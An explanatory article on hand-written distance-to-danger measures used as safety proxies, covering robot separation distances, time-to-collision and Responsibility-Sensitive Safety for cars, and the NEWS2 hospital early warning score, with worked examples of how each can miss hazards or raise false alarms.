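# Hand-Specified Distance-to-Danger Measures and How They Fail as Safety Proxies

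## What a distance-to-danger measure is

A distance-to-danger measure, or margin measure, is a number that represents how far a situation is from harm. People define these measures by hand. They choose something a sensor can read, write a formula for it, and set a value at which a machine or a person should act. Factories, cars and hospitals rely on them.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied a factory cell in which a laser scanner covers the floor around a robot arm, in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. The arm stops when a worker comes closer than 1.744 metres. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues, 2025) describes a car brake that a team at Bosch designed and simulated. It applies moderate force when a predicted collision is two seconds away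 or less and the car needs all the remaining distance to stop. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) reports that bedside monitors in five intensive care units at a university hospital sounded an alarm by default when a patient's heart rate left the range from 50 to 130 beats per minute.

### The common form

Let s stand for a situation, such as the positions and speeds of everything nearby or the state of a patient. A margin measure gives each situation a number, m(s). The designer first decides which situations count as harm, called the failure set, and then writes m so that m(s) is below zero inside that set and zero or above everywhere else. A system that uses the measure acts when m(s) falls below a threshold, usually set above zero so that the system acts before the harm occurs.

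Control engineers use this form under several names. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "target function", and *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) calls it the "margin function". Both note that designers typically choose a signed distance, which is the distance to the edge of the failure set, counted as negative when the system is inside the set.

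In one of the test problems that Nakamura and colleagues use, a simulated car must keep out of a circle with a radius of half a metre. Their margin, m, is the square of the car's distance from the centre, minus 0.25. A signed distance would be the distance from the centre, minus 0.5. Both are zero at the edge of the circle and negative inside it, so they describe the same failure set, but their values differ everywhere except at the edge. One metre from the centre, the first formula gives 0.75 and the second 0.5; at two metres, they give 3.75 and 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the car 0.87 metres from the centre under the first formula and one metre from it under the second. The failure set determines only the sign of m, and the designer chooses its magnitude.

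Neither formula includes the car's heading, so a car driving straight at the circle gets the same margin as one driving away from it. A plain distance also does not mark the boundary of the unavoidable-failure set, the larger set of situations from which harm follows whatever the system does next, even if no harm has occurred yet.

The designer also chooses where zero lies, and this choice is easy to lose track of. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) takes its rule for robots that share space with people from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for such robots. Under this rule, the measured distance between human and robot must stay at or above a required distance. A natural margin is the measured distance minus the required distance, with a threshold of zero. The arm then behaves exactly as it would if the margin were the measured distance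 alone and the threshold were the required distance, 1.744 metres. But a negative margin now means that a worker is standing too close, not that the arm has hit anyone.

Heart rate is similar. The margin is the distance to the nearer edge of the physiological band, the range of a vital sign that people treat as safe. With a band of 50 to 130, a heart rate of 70 has a margin of 20 and a heart rate of 135 has a margin of minus 5. Zero marks the edge of a band that somebody chose. The harm lies somewhere beyond that edge, and a heart rate of 135 is not itself an injury.

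In each of the three examples, people chose four things.

| System | Variable | Formula | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Positions of worker and arm | Distance between them | 1.744 metres | Stop the arm |
| Car | Positions and speeds of both vehicles | Time left until the predicted collision | 2 seconds, plus a condition on stopping distance | Brake at 4 m/s², a little under half of full force |
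| Bedside monitor | Heart rate | Distance to the nearer edge of the band | Zero, at 50 or 130 beats per minute | Sound an alarm |

Other teams have set different alarm rules for much the same hazard. One hospital-ward system in the review *From perception to response* alerted nurses when a heart rate stayed outside 50 to 120 for at least 14 minutes. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* simulated alarms above 120 and below 40, with no waiting period. A steady heart rate of 45 would set off the ward system and the system described earlier, but not the simulated alarms. A steady 125 would set off the ward system and the simulated alarms, but not the system described earlier. For cars, the simplified emergency brake in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) brakes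 partially below 1.6 seconds and fully below 0.6.

Some choices are harder to see because they are built into the formula. The required distance for a robot depends on how fast the designer assumes a person can approach. Bajrami and colleagues use 1.6 metres per second, the worst-case walking speed in another ISO standard. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes half that speed, 0.8 metres per second, citing its small workspace.

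The action can be gradual. In the factory cells, the arm runs at full speed while the worker is outside an outer warning field, slows in proportion to how far the worker has crossed it, and stops when the worker reaches the inner protective field. Different people can also make different choices. In the intensive care units, the hospital set the default band, nurses could change it for a patient, and the monitor returned to the default when the next patient took the bed.

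### Three uses

So far the measure has served as a trigger. When it crosses a threshold, a warning sounds or a machine stops. Wang and colleagues break a trigger for automated systems, called a safety filter, into three parts. A monitor checks whether the main controller's proposed action would keep the system safe. A fallback controller can keep the system within safe states. When the check fails, an intervention rule either hands control to the fallback or changes the proposed action as little as possible.

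People also use the same number to compare systems or to count near misses after the event. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated drives for testing AI systems, uses time-to-collision (TTC), the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. It counts a drive as unsafe if the lowest TTC is under 0.5 seconds, and as a near miss if it is under 1.0 second. In March 2026 a European Commission team (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, *Will it stop?*) used TTC to compare emergency braking with adaptive cruise control on cars already on sale. They drove two car models at a stationary dummy car and recorded the TTC at which each function began to brake. Emergency braking began at shorter TTCs than adaptive cruise control and went almost at once from gentle to hard braking. Bosch's two-second rule is therefore one design for partial braking and is not a guide to when production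 cars brake.

The third use is as a target, constraint or reward for an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for the option that scores best on a stated measure. The optimizer may be a planner, a learning algorithm, or a group of people judged by the number. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the standard applications of such measures, in which a driving function can make itself safer by minimizing one of them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the designer has to weigh safety against comfort and efficiency within that one number. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use the same driving simulator and treats the design of the reward as a critical choice.

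The distance between robot and worker has all three uses. In the factory cells it is a trigger. The *Distributed Virtual Model Control* experiments use it as a metric, adding up the time the robot spent closer than the required distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds it into the robot's controller as a constraint. The controller predicts the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began a worst-case stop now, and adjusts the motion accordingly.

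The requirements on a measure depend on whether it is used as a trigger, a yardstick or a reward. A trigger only has to be right at the threshold, so the two formulas above are interchangeable for stopping the car at the edge of the half-metre circle. A yardstick has to rank situations correctly by danger, at least over the range that people compare. When the measure is a reward, an optimizer responds to differences in its value anywhere it can reach. Moving from 1 metre to 2 metres away from the centre of the circle earns 1 point under the signed distance and 3 points under the squared formula, so a learning algorithm rewarded with the squared formula would give up more speed or comfort for that extra metre. A measure's success as a trigger is therefore weak evidence that it will work as a reward.

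### Why people write them by hand

People use distance-to-danger measures mainly because harm is rare. Crashes are the most direct evidence about road safety, but *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) notes that researchers often need years of crash data for meaningful statistics. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, points out that anyone who waits for crashes intervenes only after serious harm. Traffic researchers therefore turned to near misses. General Motors popularized the idea in 1968, and during the 1970s researchers developed objective ways to measure conflicts. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) lists the practical gains as shorter data collection, lower cost and richer data.

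A margin measure is also available before the harm, while there may still be time to act. The monitors in the intensive care units calculated a new heart rate every two seconds. TTC needs only positions and speeds. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) observes that measures of this kind take little computation, need no training data and have a clear physical meaning, although it proposes a learned alternative.

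Another reason to specify a measure by hand is that people can inspect it. Bajrami and colleagues modelled a straight-line rule for slowing the robot rather than a more elaborate one, partly because the safety assessor can follow it during acceptance testing. The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has also moved further toward making safety functions easy to inspect. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition requires the handbook for a robot installation to list each safety function with its inputs, outputs, response times and settings, and to give stopping distances where the robot relies on separation from people. It also requires checksums and other protection against unauthorized changes to the settings. A short formula with named constants suits these requirements well.

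However, certification can discourage later improvements. Bajrami and colleagues used camera records of where workers actually stood to propose cutting the protective distance in one cell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells in the trial. The companies were still reluctant to alter a safety concept that had passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The sample is small, but the incentive seems general. Owners have a reason to leave a measure alone once it has passed inspection, so the first version deserves more care than first versions usually get.

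For some harms, the distance to danger can't be specified by hand. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. There is no convenient measure of distance to a spill, so they learned the margin from labelled images.

### Proxies, misses and false alarms

A margin measure is a proxy that people use because it is easier to measure than the outcome that matters, which is harm such as a death, an injury or a crash. Traffic researchers acknowledge the difference by calling these formulas "surrogate safety measures". Researchers need data to find out how closely a surrogate follows the outcome, which the formula alone doesn't show. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that a great many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking the severity of encounters but not for stating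 the absolute risk.

The measure can miss a hazard by classifying it as safe, or raise a false alarm by classifying a safe situation as dangerous. With the formula fixed, moving the threshold generally reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Zimmermann and colleagues capped their partial brake at two seconds because the earlier a brake comes on, the more likely it is that the situation would have resolved without it. Their other condition, that the car must need all the remaining distance to stop, also delays braking. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) uses the same condition because waiting until the last moment at which braking can still prevent the crash reduces false activations.

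Counting these errors requires information from outside the measure. For the ward system with the 14-minute rule, two reviewers later checked 94 vital-sign alerts against nurses' observations and medical records. They judged 33 to be true and 41 false, and could not decide on the other 20. Reviewing alerts cannot find misses, because a miss produces no alert, so finding them requires working back from outcomes.

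A margin measure can rest on wrong assumptions about the hazard, the sensor, the threshold or the response. Using it as a target adds another risk, because a measure tends to stop being a good guide to what it stood for once people or machines optimize for it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

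## Writing the measure for robots and vehicles

To write a margin measure for two moving parties, a designer has to assume something about what the other party will do next. The standard formula for industrial robots assumes that a person walks straight at the machine. Most formulas for cars assume that the other driver keeps the same speed, but one assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. Changing one of these assumptions can more than double the distance that a system keeps.

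### The separation distance for robots

The required distance between a person and a robot comes from ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), where its name is the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives it as a sum of six lengths:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot is still.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time, before it starts to brake.
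- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second toward an arm that is moving toward them at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking, if it slows evenly. Adding a combined 0.2 metres for C and the two position errors gives a required distance of 1.09 metres.

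The person's own movement makes up well over half of that total, which therefore depends on an assumed speed. If the person lunges at 2.5 metres per second, the required distance becomes 1.45 metres. A system still set to 1.09 metres would trigger on time, but even with a perfect sensor, the person would reach the arm after about 0.34 seconds, while the arm was still moving at roughly 0.2 metres per second. If the designer assumes 0.8 metres per second instead, as the team with the small workspace did, the same robot needs only 0.77 metres.

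The specification sets a fixed human speed for systems that can't measure it. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives this speed as 1.6 metres per second when the person is more than half a metre away and 2.0 when they are closer, presumably because a reaching hand is faster than a walking body. Most installations fall under this rule. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that typical systems do not monitor human speed and instead use distance zones, like the warning and protective fields in the factory cells.

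A designer can also solve the formula for speed. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does this to find how fast a robot may move toward a person at a given distance. The arm in the example may approach at 1.0 metre per second when the person is 1.09 metres away and at about 0.5 metres per second when they are 0.7 metres away, and it must be stationary at 0.36 metres. This lets the robot keep working as someone approaches, but each speed limit depends on the same assumed walking pace.

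The robot's own terms need checking as much as the person's. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example with a top speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. The total is 0.236 metres, before any allowance for the sensor. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 metres per second over 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, which would bring the total to 0.436 metres. The stopping distance may belong to a slower movement than the top speed. Multiplying half the speed by the stopping time is a quick check for this kind of mismatch.

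Reaction time is also easy to underestimate. Bricher and Müller flashed a light bulb in front of their camera and timed how long the robot took to slow to its permitted speed. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera took a picture, because the system then had to run most of its processing twice. The formula has to use this longest delay, since an average would make the distance too short in the worst cases.

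Bricher and Müller also left out the stopping term. Their robot only slows down, to a speed at which a collision should stay within limits on force and pressure. That changes the failure set, because contact within those limits no longer counts as harm. Their distances therefore don't measure the same thing as those of a system that must prevent contact.

The formula now has more legal weight. The foreword to the new ISO 10218-2, which covers complete installations, lists the content of ISO/TS 15066 among the main additions (ISO, 2025). According to Hartmann and colleagues, the separation formulas moved into Annex L, which is binding, and the tables of force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body moved into an annex that is only informative. The new standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe for people to share. The separation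 distance supports that choice, since two identical arms need different distances if their sensors, loads or speeds differ.

### Two cars in one lane

In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed grading a traffic event by the time left until the two vehicles collide, now called time to collision (TTC). TTC uses the vehicles' actual speeds, since cars have no standard speed to assume, as there is for people walking. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 50 metres behind one travelling at 20 metres per second, it closes the gap at 10 metres per second, so its TTC is 5 seconds.

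*Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on highways* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) points out that TTC is undefined when the car ahead is faster. At equal speeds, calculating TTC means dividing by zero, and software usually treats the result as infinite. Some controllers use the inverse, 1/TTC, which falls to zero when the gap stops closing and rises without limit as the gap approaches zero.

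Headway is a simpler measure. It is the time the rear car needs to cover the gap at its present speed, whatever the car ahead is doing. Strictly, headway is measured from front bumper to front bumper and so includes the length of a car, but many writers use the word for the gap alone, so a threshold may refer to either. The two-second rule is a threshold on headway.

Required deceleration, often called DRAC, is how hard the rear car must brake to match the speed of the car ahead just before touching it. If the car ahead keeps its speed, DRAC equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues also examine the "potential indicator of collision with urgent deceleration", or PICUD. This is the gap that would remain if both cars made an emergency stop and the rear driver reacted late, so a negative value means the cars would crash.

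The table shows these four measures for two situations. In the first, both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 2 metres apart. In the second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 60 metres from a stationary one. PICUD uses a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 8 m/s² for both cars.

| Measure | Assumption about the car ahead | Both at 30 m/s, 2 m apart | Stationary car 60 m ahead |
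|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Keeps its speed | Infinite | 2 s |
| Headway | None | 0.07 s | 2 s |
| Required deceleration | Keeps its speed | 0 | 7.5 m/s² |
| PICUD | Brakes as hard as the rear car | −28 m | −26 m |

In the first situation, TTC and required deceleration show no danger because the gap is not closing. But if the front car braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it in about 0.7 seconds, before a driver with a one-second reaction time had touched the brake pedal. Headway and PICUD both indicate this danger. In the second situation, the driver obeys the two-second rule with a headway of exactly two seconds, but avoiding a crash takes close to full braking on a dry road, with no time to react.

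TTC and required deceleration can rank two situations differently. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. A car closing at 5 m/s from 15 metres away and one closing at 30 m/s from 90 metres away both have a TTC of 3 seconds, but the first must brake at 0.8 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, and the second at 5 m/s². A single TTC threshold for all speeds will therefore be too cautious at low closing speeds, too lax at high ones, or both.

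Adding more factors to a formula does not necessarily fix it. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues checked whether each measure's value moves in the right direction when one input changes. A warning index that included road grip failed this check because better grip raised the danger shown by the index when the car ahead was faster. This check can be done on paper with just the formula, and it catches errors that a few test drives might miss. None of the surrogate measures they tested accounts for vehicle mass, so a lorry and a small car at the same gap and speed get the same value.

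### Turns and crossings

The measures above treat the road as a line. At a junction, two vehicles approach the same spot from different directions, so there is no single gap to divide by a closing speed.

Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other arriving there. If a car clears the crossing point and a cyclist reaches it 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. It requires no prediction, and an observer can measure it reliably from video. But it can be measured only after the encounter is over, which makes it more useful for comparing junctions than for triggering a brake. It also doesn't reflect evasive effort, so a cyclist who braked hard to arrive 0.8 seconds after the car gets the same score as one who coasted. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues turn it into a forecast by assuming that both parties hold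 their speed, which is also the assumption behind TTC.

Two-dimensional TTC applies that assumption to the plane. *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration* (Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that replaces each vehicle with a circle. Let p be the position of one vehicle relative to the other, v its relative velocity and φ the diameter of the circles. The circles touch when the length of p + v·t equals φ. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in t, whose smallest positive solution is the TTC. If the equation has no real solution, the circles never touch and the TTC is infinite.

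That last condition means a small change in position can make the TTC jump from a couple of seconds to infinity. Suppose two cars are approaching the same point at right angles to each other, both at 10 metres per second, and each is modelled as a circle 4 metres across. The first car is 20 metres from the point. If the second car is also 20 metres away, the TTC is 1.7 seconds. If it is 25 metres away, the cars would just clip each other and the TTC is 2.1 seconds. At 26 metres, they would just miss and the TTC is infinite.

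Bends cause a different error. A car travelling at 8 metres per second around a curve with a radius of 25 metres may, for a moment, point straight at a parked car 16 metres away. The TTC is 2 seconds, but by then a driver who follows the curve will be about 5 metres to one side. Roundabouts produce this false alarm constantly. The opposite error can also occur, because a car about to turn across someone's path has no predicted collision until it starts turning.

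Nick Zinat Matin and colleagues instead propose a second-order TTC, which assumes that each driver holds the steering wheel at a fixed angle and keeps constant pressure on the pedal, so the predicted paths can bend. An earlier version by other researchers included acceleration but kept its direction fixed, which is wrong in a turn because the acceleration turns with the car. The new version has no convenient formula, so a search algorithm has to find the collision time. In simulations and recorded traffic, it predicted collision times more accurately than the constant-speed version, especially when a vehicle was turning, but it still fails when a driver straightens the wheel.

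*AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption about the other driver with a forecast. A neural network predicts several possible paths for each nearby vehicle and gives each path a probability, so the TTC becomes a distribution of values. The forecast can reflect how drivers react to one another. However, people can no longer read the assumption about the other driver from the formula, and being able to do so was one of the main reasons for writing a measure by hand.

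In *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a different quantity, evasive acceleration. It is the smallest constant acceleration, in any direction, that would keep two vehicles from ever touching if added to their relative motion. It extends required deceleration from braking in a lane to braking, speeding up or swerving, by either vehicle or both.

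In the earlier example of two cars at a crossing, when both are 20 metres away, they need a relative acceleration of about 2 m/s² to miss each other. If the second car is instead 25 metres away, they need only about 0.2 m/s², and at 26 metres they need none. Between the first two cases, TTC rises by about a quarter while the evasive acceleration falls by a factor of ten. The evasive acceleration then reaches zero without a jump.

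Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in recorded traffic. In one merge at a junction, a car braked to let another in. The evasive acceleration peaked at 1.21 m/s² and then fell as the braking took effect. Two-dimensional TTC kept falling, reached its lowest value of 1.64 seconds when the cars needed only another 0.07 m/s² to miss, and then jumped to infinity. A program that learned from TTC would receive its heaviest penalty just as the driver finished avoiding the collision. In a side-on crash in Hunan, China, evasive acceleration was 1.25 m/s² at 1.7 seconds before impact and 32 m/s² at 0.1 seconds, which is far more than tyres can deliver. Evasive acceleration also separated 658 reconstructed crashes from ordinary conflicts better than six other measures did.

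Cheng and colleagues list three limits of the new measure: it treats acceleration in every direction as equally easy, it covers only two road users at a time, and it leaves out how severe a crash would be. The first can matter a lot. For the car heading toward a stationary one 60 metres ahead, braking takes 7.5 m/s², but a sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s² would carry a car of ordinary width clear. The formula uses the lower sideways figure even if there is a wall or a lorry in the next lane.

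Cheng and colleagues also describe the measure as free of hand-set parameters, which seems slightly overstated, because someone still has to choose how far ahead to look and how to project the current motion. If they assume constant speed, the two cars travelling 2 metres apart at 30 metres per second have an evasive acceleration of zero, because they won't collide as long as both drivers continue as they are.

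### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

To catch the tailgating car, a measure has to allow for the car ahead braking. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, assumes that it brakes as hard as it can. Meanwhile the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes at some minimum rate. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give the smallest safe gap as

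d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_r is the weakest braking to expect from the rear car, and b_f is the hardest braking to expect from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

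If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second reaction time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap depends on how hard the designer assumes the rear car will brake. At 4 m/s², the terms are 30 + 1 + 128 − 56, and the gap is about 103 metres. At 8 m/s², the third term halves to 64, and the gap is about 39 metres. The 64-metre difference comes entirely from the designer's assumption, since the traffic situation is the same in both cases.

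| Assumed braking by the rear car | Required gap | As headway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 103 m | 3.4 s |
| 5 m/s² | 77 m | 2.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s |

At this speed, then, the two-second rule is equivalent to RSS with an assumed 6 m/s². Someone who uses the rule has made a choice about brakes without seeing it. This is a large part of the case for RSS. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an RSS rule pairs a condition with a proper response. The car must be able to check the condition from present values alone, and if the condition holds, carrying out the response must keep the car safe from then on. Computer scientists use preconditions in the same way when they prove that a program is correct. (Whether braking is a safe response in a given situation is a separate matter.)

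The condition also depends on assumptions about other drivers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* argues that this is unavoidable because no one can guarantee future safety without them, which seems right. TTC also depends on an assumption, that the car ahead will not brake, but that assumption doesn't appear in the formula as a number that an inspector could question.

A proof still covers only what its formula describes. Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula compares where the two cars stop and does not check whether they collide on the way. Suppose the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8, with the other values as before. The rear car needs 95 metres to stop and the front car 112.5, so the formula requires no gap. During the rear car's one-second reaction time, the gap shrinks by 3 metres, then by another 4.5 before the speeds match. The cars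 therefore collide if they start less than 7.5 metres apart, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for cases in which the rear car has the better brakes. They found the flaw by modelling the whole manoeuvre, and a plot of the two positions over time would reveal it in any similar formula.

More broadly, they accept the physics but ask how a car could know the input values. This criticism comes from collaborators, since Intel, whose test cars used RSS, funded the work and employed Weast.

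Grip limits braking and depends on the tyres, the surface, the temperature and any water or ice. It can differ between two cars on the same stretch of snowy road if one brakes on a cleared track and the other has its wheels slightly to the side. Slope also affects braking, and Wu and colleagues include it by adding the pull of gravity along the road to the car's acceleration. A 5 percent downhill reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which increases the 103-metre gap in the example to about 117 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. A car that could brake at 8 m/s² on a straight road but needs 5 m/s² to hold the bend has only about 6.2 m/s² left for braking. If it is following a car that is already on the straight, the 39-metre gap becomes 57 metres.

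It is hard to know how quickly the rear car can brake, because its brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and even harder to know how quickly the front car can stop. Most cars can't brake at much more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some owners fit better tyres and brakes, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 metres per second across a range of braking abilities, and got results from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. The largest figure is for a rear car on ice, calculated as if the front car stopped instantly. They also describe a collision that no gap would prevent, in which a car slides down one side of an icy valley, up the other and back down into the car following it.

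Koopman and colleagues reject assuming the worst case everywhere, because other drivers are unlikely to tolerate a car that leaves a kilometre in front of it on a warm summer day. They also reject putting probabilities into the formula, because the result would no longer be a proof. They add that calling a value the worst case when it is only very unlikely hides the problem.

They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions called micro-ODDs (an operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions a vehicle is built for). Each region has its own limits on grip, slope and braking, and its own gap proven to be safe. The car estimates which region it is in and switches to that region's limits and gap as conditions change. The estimate can draw on weather reports, maps and messages from other cars without treating them as certain.

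Koopman and colleagues admit that this might look like shuffling the uncertainty around, and to some extent it is. In their table, a car that assumes both vehicles have good grip keeps a gap of 40.5 metres. If its own braking has dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4 g, it needs about 100 metres, and the proof for the region it assumed gives it no protection. Still, the arrangement replaces a vague doubt about the whole formula with a narrower question that engineers can test, which is how often the car picks the wrong region. Each region also corresponds to a track test. For the rear car's braking, which shifted the gap in the earlier example from 39 to 103 metres, Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car occasionally apply its brakes to check that they still perform as assumed.

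## Writing the measure for patients

The formulas for robots and cars estimate how close two moving bodies are to touching. Most patients face no single event like a collision, so hospital measures compare their physiological readings with ranges based on what is usual in healthy adults. This assumes that a patient in trouble will have abnormal readings.

### How NEWS2 turns vital signs into a number

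The Royal College of Physicians (2017) publishes NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. NHS England recommends it for adults in all its hospitals. A nurse records six vital signs, gives each one 0 to 3 points from the table below, and adds up the points. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the total can reach 20.

| Vital sign | 3 (low) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (high) |
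|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 40 or less | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | 131 or more |
| Breaths per minute | 8 or less | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 91 or less | 92–93 | 94–95 | 96 or more | | | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 90 or less | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | 220 or more |
| Temperature (°C) | 35.0 or less | | 35.1–36.0 | 36.1–38.0 | 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | |
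| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | Confused or less responsive |

The total then determines how soon staff must check the patient again and who must come.

| Total | Minimum checks | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient |
| 3 for any one sign | Every hour | The patient's medical team reviews the case urgently |
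| 5–6 | Every hour | A clinician trained in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
| 7 or more | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

Subtracting the total from 5 gives a margin that reaches zero when the patient needs an urgent assessment. This margin does not change when a reading moves within a band. Heart rates of 51, 70 and 90 all score 0, although 70 is much further from the nearest edge of the band.

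The Royal College adds the signs together because illness rarely disturbs only one of them. A patient can reach 12 points without any sign scoring 3, so an alarm based only on extreme values would miss that patient. One extreme sign with a low total turned out to matter less. In one large set of patient records, escalating care whenever a single sign scored 3 would have added 40% to the workload and detected only 3% more bad outcomes than escalating at a total of 5. Under NEWS2, a single 3 therefore leads to a lesser response.

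The physicians, nurses and others who chose the bands drew on an analysis of hospital data, the ranges in older scores and their own discussions. They describe the evidence available at the time as "very limited and far from optimal".

### Two worked patients

Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and limits how fast it can beat. The patient is alert, with a heart rate of 88, a breathing rate of 20, an oxygen saturation of 96% without extra oxygen, a systolic pressure of 111 and a temperature of 36.5 °C. Every reading scores 0, so the total is 0 and the next check could be 12 hours away.

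A second patient is well and has just climbed some stairs. A heart rate of 112 scores 2 and a breathing rate of 22 scores another 2. Everything else is normal, so the total is 4, which wrongly ranks this patient as sicker than the first. A nurse has to assess this patient, and one more point would call for an urgent assessment.

Small changes in the first patient's readings would also raise the score from zero to 5. A heart rate of 91 (up three beats), a breathing rate of 21 (up one breath), a saturation of 95% (down one percentage point) and a pressure of 110 (down one millimetre of mercury) would score 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5. The clip that reads oxygen saturation can be wrong by more than a point. The response would change from a routine check to an urgent assessment.

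The Royal College notes that beta-blockers can cause a low heart rate, but its chart has no entry for them. The College relies on staff to make up for this, with a rule that their concern about a patient always overrides the score. A designer can find such misses before anyone uses the chart by taking a dangerous condition, adding a common drug and filling in the readings by hand.

The Royal College did change the bands for some people with chronic lung disease, in whom too much oxygen causes a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide. Doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92% in these patients. Under the original score, such a patient could get 3 points for low saturation and 2 for extra oxygen even when treatment was going as planned. Staff could lower the total by giving more oxygen, which was the wrong thing to do. NEWS2 added a second scale for these patients. On it, 88–92% scores 0, and 97%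 or more on extra oxygen scores 3, whereas a saturation of 97% scores 0 on the ordinary scale.

### Compensation

The bleeding patient's readings are normal partly because of the drug and partly because the body works to keep them normal. El-Menyar, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scoping Review on True and Relative Bradycardia in Trauma* that blood pressure depends on the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels. Output is the heart rate multiplied by the stroke volume, the amount of blood pumped with each beat.

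Suppose a heart pumps 80 millilitres per beat at 70 beats per minute, or 5.6 litres per minute. Bleeding leaves less blood to fill the heart, so each beat pumps only 60 millilitres. If the heart rate rises to 93, the output returns to 5.6 litres per minute and blood pressure holds. That heart rate scores 1 point on NEWS2. If a beta-blocker keeps the heart rate at 70, the output falls to 4.2 litres per minute. Blood pressure can still hold if the blood vessels narrow enough to raise their resistance by a third. No reading on the chart measures that narrowing, so the patient may score zero.

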